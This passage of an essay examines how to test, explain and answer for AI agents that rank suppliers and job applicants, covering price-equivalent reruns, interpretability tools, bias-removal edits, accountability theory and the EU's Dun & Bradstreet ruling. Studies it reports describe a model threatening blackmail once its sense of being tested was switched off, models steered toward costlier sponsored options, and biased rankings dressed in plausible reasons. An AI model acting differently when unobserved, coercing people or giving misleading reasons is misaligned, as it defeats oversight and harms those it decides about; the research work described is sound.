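How often a factor wins is a crude measure of its strength. Buecheler and colleagues added one sentence to the description of one product in each pair. With prices equal, GPT-4o picked the product with the added sentence almost every time, both when the sentence was neutral and when it described a best-seller with over 10,000 customers. The two sentences look equally powerful on that test. Buecheler and colleagues then raised the price of the product with the sentence in steps until GPT-4o chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of choices it wins when it costs g percent more than the other product,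 its price-equivalent is the smallest g for which

S(g) ≤ 1/2

The neutral sentence offset a price difference of 2%, and the best-seller claim offset 12.9%. Ranking wordings by the price difference they offset can reverse their ranking by how often the model chooses the product. GPT-4o chose a product marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time at equal prices, but stopped choosing it once it cost 1.6% more. It chose a product that 9 out of 10 buyers keep over one that 1 out of 10 buyers returns only 72% of the time, but that wording offset a price difference of 22.3%, even though the two descriptions state the same fact.

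The manufacturer could measure A's lead over B by raising A's price until the agent picks A in half of the runs. If a 1% increase is enough, the two options were close. If it takes 15%, B would have needed a very different bid. The result applies only to the model tested, though. An expert recommendation offset a price increase of 19.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. Buecheler and colleagues attribute the gap largely to Claude's greater sensitivity to price, not to indifference to experts.

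This takes many runs. Buecheler and colleagues used eight price levels with 24 runs at each, or 192 runs for one pair of products and 1,152 for all six pairs. Testing ten factors this way would take more than 11,000 runs. The manufacturer can save money by rerunning only the final comparison on the stored bids, but it then learns nothing about the search and the filters.

A harder problem is that factors are usually linked. Suppose the auditor suspects that the agent marks down suppliers from one country. If the auditor changes only the address on a domestic bid, the bid will have a foreign address but domestic freight charges and a two-day lead time, and the agent may react to that odd combination. Changing the freight charges and lead time as well makes the bid realistic, but if a different bid then wins, the auditor can't tell which of the three changes mattered. Karvonen and Marks had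 this difficulty with the résumés they used, because college names can also indicate prestige or region.

Changing a price in a prompt can also change what a language model assumes about details the prompt leaves out, such as competitors' prices, according to earlier work cited by Buecheler and colleagues. They reduced this risk by showing both products in full and holding the other product's price constant, but they could not rule out that a model takes a higher price as a sign of quality. If it does, the rerun still correctly measures the effect of the price, but that effect reflects perceived quality as well as cost.

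When every combination of factors is realistic, testing all of them separates the effects of factors that usually occur together. Two versions of the location and two of the certificate make four bids. Ten such factors would make 1,024, so this is practical only for a few suspected factors. Buecheler and colleagues tested three sentences in all eight combinations and found no sign that any sentence strengthened or weakened another's effect, though with six pairs of products they could have missed a moderate change.

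The auditor can also remove a whole category of text at once. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's choice with the choice that follows from trustworthy evidence alone, without a seller's manipulative material. In its financial scenarios, GPT-5.5 changed its recommendations after reading fabricated endorsements and claims of urgency. The paper scores the choice separately from the reasons, because an agent can choose correctly and still cite the seller's claims as grounds. The score for reasons, called "faithfulness", measures whether clean evidence supports each stated claim, not whether those claims produced the choice. For the purchase, the manufacturer could strip the marketing language from all three bids and see whether A still wins.

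The vendor's standing instructions can skew the ranking, as can the bids, and the manufacturer may be unable to read those instructions. In an earlier study, when operators nudged 23 leading models, most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) retested this on twelve models and looked for ways users could escape the steering. The best countermeasure cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero across two from OpenAI. As the title indicates, a short request for a table can reduce such recommendations. A manager who asks for all the bids in a table and gets a different winner has grounds to ask the vendor what is in the instructions.

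### Looking inside the model

All of these tests use only the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine the steps in between. In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal steps behind one answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", and the graph traced part of that answer through internal features that represent Texas. Such a graph comes closer than any test so far to what B is asking for, because it links a particular output to what caused it. But the researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

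In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described another method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer its state is a long list of numbers. The method calculates how a small change in that state would shift the model's final state, at the same point in the text or later, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

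J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the state at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ and then applying the model's output step gives a ranked list of the words that the state makes the model more likely to use. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens.

The words on the list need not appear in the prompt or the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes Claude completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears on the list partway through the layers, and Claude answers 8. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. The replacement matters more than the list because it tests for a necessary factor inside the model and shows that the pattern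 helped produce the answer.

In principle, an engineer could look for the pattern for a word such as "cheap" or "foreign" while the model reads the bids, replace it and see whether the winner changes. Several limits would make the result hard to use in a letter to B. The lens identifies only concepts that the model can express as a single token. It lists words without showing how they relate, so "late" might appear with no indication of whether A or B is late. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. Anthropic also estimates that these patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and that routine processing mostly bypasses them. The lens could therefore miss a habit of favouring the first bid if that habit is routine.

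A model may behave differently when the material looks like a test. In this research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in a staged scenario that gave it the opportunity, and the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. When researchers switched off those patterns and similar ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The scenario was far more dramatic than a purchase, but the result is still a reason to test a purchasing agent on real past bids instead of invented ones.

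### Repairing the hiring models

Karvonen and Marks went a step further and changed how models made decisions. After they had found differences in interview rates by race and gender, they edited the internal states of the open models in their study. They ran each model on invented texts about people of two groups, averaged its internal states for each group, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, u, that represents race or gender. They also calculated the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model then read a résumé, they changed each internal state v to

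v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction. If the midpoint is 2 and a résumé puts the state at 5, the edit moves it to 2. It leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for both race and gender, at every layer and every token.

The edit reduced gaps of up to 11 percentage points to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1. It worked on real résumés even though the directions came from a separate set of invented texts. Scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam of general ability, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the direction to zero, a simpler edit than moving the state to the midpoint, damaged Gemma-3 so badly that it stopped giving valid answers.

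The repair also helps show whether race caused the preference for résumés that mentioned Howard or Morehouse. The edit for race was built from texts that had nothing to do with those colleges, yet it greatly reduced the preference. If prestige or region had been the cause, removing race should have made little difference. This is better evidence than replacing the college name on the résumé could give, because any new name brings its own associations.

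It is still evidence about a whole set of résumés, and it doesn't explain why one applicant ranked above another. Researchers also have to know which factor to look for before they can build a direction for it. Race and gender are obvious factors to check, but a company might never think to check for a preference for formal wording or for bids formatted as a neat table.

Karvonen and Marks could only test the commercial models in their study from outside. A company that rents a model through an interface sends and receives text, and perhaps receives the probabilities of a few tokens, but it cannot see or change the model's internal states. A company that wants to inspect or edit its own ranking model can run one with published weights, and Anthropic has released its lens code for such models. The company also needs engineers who can do the work and a model good enough for the task.

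### Choosing a model that people can read

Some researchers think companies should avoid the problem altogether. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An interpretable model is one that a person can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points table. Rudin reasoned that if a separate explanation matched a black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it can't tell whether their case is one of them.

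Rudin also disputed that readable models must be less accurate. She reported that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or number of late deliveries. Her best-known example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. Having many equally accurate models makes attributions unstable, but it also supports her argument, because one of those models may well be simple.

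The philosopher Alex John London made the opposing case for medicine in the same year. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to because trials had shown that it was effective. On this view, good evidence that a system performs well can matter more than knowing how it works. If the company has such evidence about its purchasing agent, it can fairly use it to answer the auditor who asks whether A was a good choice. The evidence doesn't help B, who asked about one decision rather than the agent's average performance.

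Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see the workings of a simple, readable model were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its serious mistakes.

For supplier rankings, Rudin's argument is strongest where the manufacturer already has the numbers, such as delivered price and rejection rate. But much of a bid is prose, which someone or something has to turn into numbers before a points table can be used.

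### Letting a solver decide

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials using a language model to prepare the inputs and a solver to make the decision. The language model breaks a trial's entry criteria into the smallest checkable requirements, each with a type (a diagnosis, a laboratory value, a date) and a link to the source text. It then looks for each value in the patient's record. Values found there are marked "observed". If a value is missing, the system applies a written policy for missing information and marks the value "imputed", or leaves it "unresolved" if no policy covers it.

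The solver then checks whether all the requirements can be met at once, given the known values. It may fill in unresolved values in whatever way makes the patient eligible, and it lists those values as assumptions. A gap in the record therefore counts in the patient's favour unless a policy sets a different rule. In the shopping benchmark of Hao and colleagues, missing evidence counts as a failure instead. Either rule can be reasonable, but with VERDICT the choice is written down, and a reader can override it and rerun the decision.

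VERDICT was also somewhat more accurate than the alternatives. With GPT-5-mini as its language model, it agreed with the official judgments on 83.8% of 363 patient-trial pairs. Its F1 score, which balances wrong acceptances against missed ones and has a maximum of 1, was 0.828, compared with 0.776 for the best matcher that used a language model alone. Another system that also used a solver scored 0.700, so adding a solver does not guarantee better results.

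The larger difference was in consistency. Language-model matchers that received the policies for missing information in their prompt reached the required decision in only 65% to 68% of cases. When the researchers applied the policies to each criterion for them, the best result was 81%. This matters to any company that pastes its purchasing policy into an agent's instructions and assumes that the agent follows it.

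The researchers then rewrote patients' records to remove the reasons that language-model matchers had given for a rejection. The matchers classified the patient as eligible after the change in only 27% to 65% of cases, depending on the matcher. A clinician checked a sample of the rewritten records and found about 80% valid, so faulty rewriting may explain some of the failures, but it is unlikely to explain most of them for the matchers with the lowest percentages.

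VERDICT's design guarantees that it passes this test, as long as its language model has translated the texts correctly. The patient records were synthetic and unusually tidy. The finding that clinicians prefer VERDICT's explanations comes from one clinician, who compared 16 pairs of explanations for each of two rival systems.

The researchers traced all 59 cases in which VERDICT with GPT-5-mini disagreed with the official judgments. Only 10 came from misreading the text. In 31, the system had filled in missing information differently from the people who made the judgments. Those people had never written down how they treated missing information. Three involved criteria that nobody could decide from a patient's chart.

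A manufacturer that wrote out its criteria would have the same difficulty. "Delivers within six weeks" is easy to state, but the policy needs a rule for bids that give no delivery date. "Would help us out in an emergency" is harder. The company can drop it, but then the ranking leaves out something its buyers care about. It can substitute something measurable, such as the distance to the supplier's nearest warehouse, and reward suppliers for the wrong thing. Or it can ask a language model to rate each supplier's helpfulness from 1 to 10 and add the rating to the formula. B could then see that it lost because it got a 6 and A got an 8, but it would still need an explanation of those ratings.

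VERDICT also decides only whether a patient qualifies and doesn't rank those who do. For the machined part, a solver could apply the hard constraints and show exactly why a supplier failed one. But A, B and C all passed, so to rank them, someone still has to decide how much a better delivery record is worth in money and write that down as a weight, or leave that decision to the model.

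## Whether a manager can answer for a ranking nobody can fully explain

If the manufacturer leaves the final comparison to the model, the purchasing manager still signs the order. The auditor and Supplier B will question that manager, and even careful reruns may give only part of the answer. Some philosophers conclude it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for what such a system does. Whether they are right depends largely on what the manager is supposed to answer for.

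### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their own conduct to a forum that can question and judge it. The actor may then face consequences. Bovens was writing about EU institutions, but the definition fits a company just as well.

The manager is the actor here and has several forums. The auditor can question and criticise the manager but usually can't punish anyone. Bovens still counts this as accountability, because the consequences may come from someone else, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament acts on it. In the company, the board would act. Supplier B can ask questions too, but the manager can ignore them unless the law or the tender rules give B a right to an answer. Each forum also judges by its own criteria, which Bovens calls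 the problem of many eyes. The same order could satisfy an auditor who checks it against the purchasing policy and still seem unfair to B.

Publishing the purchasing procedure would make the company more transparent, but Bovens doesn't count transparency alone as accountability, since nobody in particular has to examine what the company publishes.

People often use "responsible" to mean accountable, but they also use it to mean causally responsible, blameworthy or legally liable. Someone is causally responsible if they helped bring about the result. A software vendor's engineer whose update moved B from first place to second is causally responsible, but may never have to explain it to anyone. Blame is a judgement that someone acted wrongly, and a manager can give a full account without being blamed. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and a company can have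 that duty even if no employee did anything wrong.

Causes still matter to a forum. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability includes establishing facts, "assigning causality and responsibility", and judging conduct and the reasons given for it. But on Bovens's definition, the manager has to explain the manager's own conduct. That covers the instruction to the agent, the checks and the approval, though not obviously the calculations inside the model.

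### An argument that no manager can answer

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. One can answer for a decision only if one can explain it.
2. To explain a decision is to state what produced it.
3. Nobody can reliably state what produced a learned system's ranking.
4. So no manager can answer for such a ranking.

The conclusion follows if the three claims above it are true, and each has something in its favour.

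The claim that answering requires an explanation is ambiguous, because "answering" can mean giving a satisfactory account or being obliged to give one. A treasurer who has lost the receipts can't give a satisfactory account of the spending, but still has to face the auditor and must also answer for losing the receipts. Being unable to meet an obligation doesn't remove it. A manager who tells the auditor "I don't know why the agent preferred A" has given an account, which the auditor can judge to be poor.

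The sceptic can reply that the treasurer could have kept the receipts, but the manager could not have read the model's weights, however careful they were, and that it is unfair to demand what nobody could have provided. This is a good reply if the manager had no choice. But a manager who was free to compare the bids themselves, or to ask for a rerun before signing, chose to rely on a ranking they couldn't explain and can answer for that choice. If the company ordered the manager to use the agent and left no time for checks, whoever gave the order is more responsible.

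Even if an explanation must state the cause, justifying a choice is different from explaining it. The manager can defend the order with facts about A, much as doctors defended aspirin with trial results. The manager's approval is also a separate decision from the agent's ranking, and the manager may know exactly what led to it, for example that A's certificate was valid, its price was within budget and two of its customers gave good references.

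But a sound justification can conceal an unfair cause. Claude 4 Sonnet recommended a résumé under one name but rejected it under the name "Todd Baker", giving job-related reasons that a manager could have repeated in good faith. Whether the company treated an applicant fairly depends on what caused the decision, so the sceptic is right to ask for the cause when an applicant complains of unfair treatment. The cause matters much less to whether A was a good supplier. But a manager who approved A only because the agent ranked it first can't explain the approval without explaining the ranking.

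Nobody can give a complete account of what produced the ranking, but forums rarely ask for one. A rerun with a different price can show whether price decided the contract, and the filter's log may show why a fourth supplier disappeared. But nobody can rerun the comparison once the provider has retired the model, so whether the manager can answer B may depend on whether the company kept the final prompt and secured access to that model version months earlier.

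The argument works against a manager who claims to know everything that put A first, but not against one who claims only to have had good grounds for relying on the ranking, provided those grounds exist.

### The responsibility gap

The point about fairness has a longer history. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can justly take responsibility for some of the outcomes learning machines produce. He starts from the principle that people are responsible for something only if they have enough control over it, meaning they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.

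Matthias says that an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user, because it specifies what the machine will do. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no one expects candles to explode.

A machine that learns can behave in ways that aren't specified in any manual. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias adds that such a system learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works and don't show that anyone built it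 badly.

In his view, human supervision can't always close the gap. Some machines work too fast to supervise, or have information that the supervisor lacks. Others, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, are needed only because no expert is available to check every result.

The gap is smaller for a purchasing agent than in Matthias's clearest cases, which are machines that keep learning while people use them. A rented language model usually keeps the same weights until the provider updates it, so the company can test the version it is going to use. Testing lets the company find out how often the order of the bids changes the winner, though it doesn't make every ranking predictable.

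Matthias rejects statistics of this kind as an answer. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. That is true, but people regularly take responsibility for risks without being able to predict the particular accident. Suppose a manager knows that reversing the order of the bids changes the winner in a tenth of close contests, and signs off on a close one without checking. The manager couldn't have known that this ranking would be among that tenth, but knew about the risk and could have reduced it.

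Matthias also assumes that society can't do without these machines. He concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. With three bids on a machined part, there is an alternative, because a buyer can read them. Whoever decided to use an agent therefore had other options and can explain the decision.

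A person can be accountable for an outcome without being to blame for it. Matthias describes a NASA technician who is steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame the technician, he says, and society bears the loss. But NASA could and should still require the technician to explain what happened.

The remaining gap covers only errors that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or tested for, in a system the company had good reason to use. Someone still has to bear the loss. Matthias points out that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and a company could treat these errors the same way.

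### When the nearest person takes the blame

Matthias worried that nobody could justly take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents after which the public blamed someone anyway. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to mean a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. Blaming the person closest to the technology protects its reputation.

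One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Plant managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

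Elish's discussion of the 2009 Air France crash, which killed 228 people, is closer to the manager's situation. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the aircraft then crashes because the handover went badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. A software vendor's contract could have the same effect if it required the customer to review every recommendation before acting on it. Every bad order would then be a failure of review, however little the reviewer could see.

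Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already established the fault.

The purchasing manager is more exposed to blame than those technicians because the manager saw at least a one-page summary. That summary and the recorded approval suggest that the manager had the facts, even if the summary left out the supplier that dropped out at the search stage. A decision record that preserves the search results and the screen would show the omission, which would protect the manager as well as help the losing bidder.

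Elish studied how the press and the public saw a handful of famous accidents, not who was legally liable for them. Her cases show that operators can be blamed for failures they had little control over, but not how often this happens. Most disputes about suppliers never reach the press, though a discriminatory hiring system could. The operators at Three Mile Island did make serious mistakes, and a manager who ignores an obvious warning also deserves some blame, even if the vendor deserves more.

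### Answering for people

Managers already answer for decisions by their staff that they can't fully explain. Before the manufacturer bought its agent, a human buyer might have ranked the bids, and the manager would have signed the order without knowing what went on in the buyer's head. Matthias notes this parallel himself, describing examinations and psychological tests as ways of coping with our inability to look into other people's heads.

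Asking the buyer for reasons may help less than it seems. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which people were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. A shopping agent makes much the same mistake when it favours the first product on a list and cites its quality as the reason.

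Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a detail found only in the face they had rejected. This effect is called choice blindness. Both experiments involved quick choices with little at stake, and a professional buyer who has spent a week on three bids probably knows more about their own reasons.

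Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use findings of this kind to argue against holding machines to a stricter standard than people. They support a right to an explanation but object to demands for a system's inner workings. People usually explain even important decisions in a few sentences that name the most decisive of three or four factors. Courts and officials accept such reasons without asking how the person's brain produced them. Zerilli and colleagues want machine decisions explained at the same level, in terms of something like beliefs and goals, an approach Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance.

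*Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, by Hill, breaks that argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want the AI systems to be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise, which does look doubtful because AI systems and people could both fall short of a reasonable standard. Similarly, a company whose lorries and vans have equally bad brakes still has reason to fix the lorries.

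Other philosophers defend the stricter standard. They argue that when a technical detail makes a machine go wrong, only an explanation of its design will help. If the agent always picks the first bid, an account of what it "wanted" from a supplier would be wrong and would lead engineers to look for the fault in the wrong place. The stockings experiment suggests that people sometimes need this kind of explanation too. But a human buyer who favours one position affects one company's orders, while the same model may rank bids for thousands of companies and favour the same position in all of them.

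Giving reasons can also change how people behave afterwards. A buyer who tells the manager that delivery matters most has some incentive to act that way next time, if only to seem consistent. The manager can point out lapses, and the buyer's job may depend on avoiding them. An agent's explanation doesn't affect its next ranking unless someone includes it in the next prompt. The buyer's reasons are therefore more useful to the manager than the agent's explanation, even if the buyer partly made them up at the time.

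The proposal by Zerilli and colleagues has also become too easy to satisfy. They wrote it before agents could produce fluent reasons on request. Any agent can now name one decisive factor in a few sensible sentences, but evidence on self-explanations shows that they often omit a factor that mattered as much.

Managers can also test an agent in ways they can't test a person. A buyer can't forget the bids and rank them again after seeing them in a different order, and employees' right to privacy limits how far a manager can investigate their motives. An engineer can run the agent 120 times in an afternoon without infringing anyone's rights. It therefore seems reasonable to ask for more testing of an agent than of a buyer, but not for a complete account of its inner workings, since no buyer could give one of their own.

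### The right supplier for the wrong reason

Suppose the agent ranked A first only because A's bid was listed first, but A was in fact the better supplier. Under the manufacturer's own purchasing formula, A would have beaten B by 69 points to 67.

If the manager applied the formula before signing, it was part of what led to the approval, and the manager can give it as the reason in the letter to B. If the manager applied it only after B complained, it is still good evidence that A deserved the contract. The manager can then truthfully write that a later check supported the result, but can't give the formula as the reason A was chosen.

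The auditor should still object to the process. If a human buyer gave every contract to a friend, and the friend's firm happened to be the best this time, the company would still end the arrangement, because the next contract might go to a poor supplier for the same reason. The manager can defend the order to A and still have to answer for using an agent that didn't compare the bids.

### Two hundred approvals a day

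Suppose the manager approves 200 rankings in an eight-hour day. The records would show that a person reviewed every order, but even without breaks, the manager would have an average of only 2.4 minutes to read the three bids and the agent's summary for each one.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on such oversight. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, while others tell officials to use their own judgement or require their involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people are generally bad at overseeing algorithms, so the evidence doesn't support the policies' assumption that they can do it well. People tend to defer to the algorithm (automation bias), and an official can satisfy a rule against fully automated decisions by rubber-stamping each one.

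Green's second criticism is that such policies do harm when the oversight fails. They make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. Although meant to protect people, they also create a moral crumple zone by shifting blame from the leaders who adopted the system to the front-line staff who were supposed to catch its mistakes.

The aviation research Elish cites suggests that practice won't solve the problem. Pilots generally pay less attention as automation increases, and skills fade when the machine does the work. A manager who hasn't compared bids unaided for a year may be worse at spotting a bad ranking than on the first day. More information may not help either. In the apartment-price experiment, seeing the model's workings made people worse at catching its serious mistakes.

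Green's evidence comes from government and from before 2023, so it doesn't measure how people respond to an agent that writes a persuasive summary. A company could measure this for its own staff by planting 20 rankings with known faults, such as an expired certificate, among a week's approvals and stopping those orders before they go out. If the manager catches only three of the 20, the company shouldn't tell its auditor that human review prevents bad orders. Green proposes a similar requirement for public bodies. Before adopting an algorithm, they would have to show that the planned oversight works and then submit their case to public review.

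The manager might do better to check fewer rankings properly. If a share q of rankings is faulty and the manager checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty ranking is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 2% of rankings are faulty and the manager checks ten a day, the chance of finding at least one faulty ranking is about 18% on any one day and 98% over 20 working days. The formula assumes that the manager recognises a fault when checking carefully. In those 20 days the agent would produce 4,000 rankings, about 80 of them faulty, and the manager would expect to find four. Finding four would show that something is wrong with the agent, but it would not protect most of the suppliers affected.

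The manager can answer for how they chose the sample and what they did after finding a fault, but they can't truthfully claim to have judged each of the 200 orders. If they told their superiors that the workload made proper review impossible, and nobody acted, the superiors have to explain why.

### The executive who never saw the ranking

The executive in charge of purchasing chose the vendor two years ago and has never heard of Supplier B. Bovens describes the difficulty of finding the right person to question in a large organisation as the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex technology makes this harder, though people still expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong. Bovens distinguishes four ways for a forum to deal with it:

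| Approach | Who answers | What this would mean for the order to A |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The organisation as a whole | B complains to the manufacturer and needn't find out which employee did what |
| Hierarchical | The person at the top, who then questions those below | The executive answers to the board, and the manager answers to the executive |
| Collective | Any member, for the whole organisation | The board could pick any buyer in the department and hold them accountable for the order |
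| Individual | Each person, for their own contribution | The executive answers for choosing the vendor and the manager for approving the order |

Bovens thinks collective accountability suits only special cases, such as a small cabinet whose members decide together. He considers the individual approach the fairest, because it judges people by what they did. The hierarchical approach is simpler for an outsider, but it can punish someone at the top out of proportion to their part in the failure.

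With a purchasing agent, the individual approach has its own weakness. The model developer may have tested the model properly, the vendor followed the developer's advice, the executive chosen a reputable vendor, and the manager checked everything on the screen. Each can justify their own part, but B may still have lost because of how the parts worked together. Someone has to answer for the combination, and the developer and the vendor never see all of it. The manufacturer put the parts together, so it is the natural candidate, with the executive speaking for it.

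The sceptical argument is weak when applied to the executive's own conduct. The board can ask why the company chose this vendor, whether anyone tested the agent on real past bids, and who decided that one manager could approve 200 rankings a day. The executive can answer these questions without knowing anything about the model's weights. "The vendor's demonstration gave very clear reasons for each ranking" would be a poor answer, because an agent can easily produce clear reasons.

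The executive can't explain from personal knowledge why A ranked above B, and shouldn't pretend to. Rules in some industries require a company to name a responsible executive in advance. These rules settle who must appear before the regulator, but to explain the ranking, the executive still depends on records and tests the company arranged before anyone complained.

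## What affected people are entitled to be told

The records and tests that the executive relies on also limit what the company can tell the people it turned down. Borrowers, job applicants, couriers and sellers on online marketplaces all have a legal right to an explanation somewhere in Europe or the United States. A business that loses a private contract, as Supplier B did, usually has no such right.

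Suppose the manufacturer also uses an agent to rank applicants for jobs at its plant. In the EU, a rejected applicant may be able to demand far more than B can. The leading judgment on what a company must tell such a person arose from a dispute over a phone contract.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in judging people's credit. The customer, whom the courts call CK, asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

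She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision made solely by automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 lets people see the data a company holds on them. For automated decisions, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

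According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK this information. The firm challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the Austrian court considered this too little for her to understand the result. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the firm had done enough, even though the firm had given her no further information.

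CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which had to decide what the firm should hand over. The court appointed an expert, who listed four things: the personal data the firm had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

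The Vienna court had reason to want a check, because CK had been told that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR requires in such a case, and the judgment came in February 2025, more than five years after CK's first win. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release, explains that the Court interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court. The judgment therefore set the standard but didn't decide what CK would finally receive.

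### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court held that Article 15 gives people like CK a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. The Court based this on the purpose of the right, since people can't sensibly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

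The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful. Equal weighting and a good score could plausibly describe some assessment, but not the one that kept CK from getting her contract. The Court treated this mismatch as two issues. If the firm had never shown CK the profile it prepared for the phone company, she could obtain that profile as her own personal data. The firm also had to explain how it reached the result it actually used.

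Sending a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people couldn't understand either one. The manufacturer's job applicant shows why. Suppose the company rejects applicants automatically if they score below 60, and

score = 0.5 × experience + 0.3 × qualifications + 0.2 × availability

An applicant with 50, 70 and 50 points scores 56. If the company sends only the formula, the applicant doesn't know what counted as experience or how many points each job earned. Sending the agent's whole log instead leaves the applicant to work out which of its hundreds of lines of searches and prompts mattered.

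A better letter would list the data the company used, such as job dates, certificates and the shifts the applicant could work. It would state that experience counted for half, and that 58 points for experience instead of 50 would have been enough for an interview. It should also state what would earn the extra eight points, such as another year on similar machines. The applicant could then point out that the agent had overlooked a job.

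If a language model judged the applications without a formula, the company couldn't copy these numbers from a policy and would have to rerun the comparison with altered applications to find out what mattered. The Court held that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain, so the manufacturer can't refuse on the ground that nobody can read the model's weights. But the judgment doesn't require anyone to read them, because the Court wants an explanation at roughly the level at which people explain their own decisions, as Zerilli and colleagues recommended. The Court also requires the explanation to describe what really happened.

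### What a change in the data would have done

The Court suggested that, for an assessment like CK's, the Vienna court could find this standard met if she were told to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which even a company that rents its model can produce.

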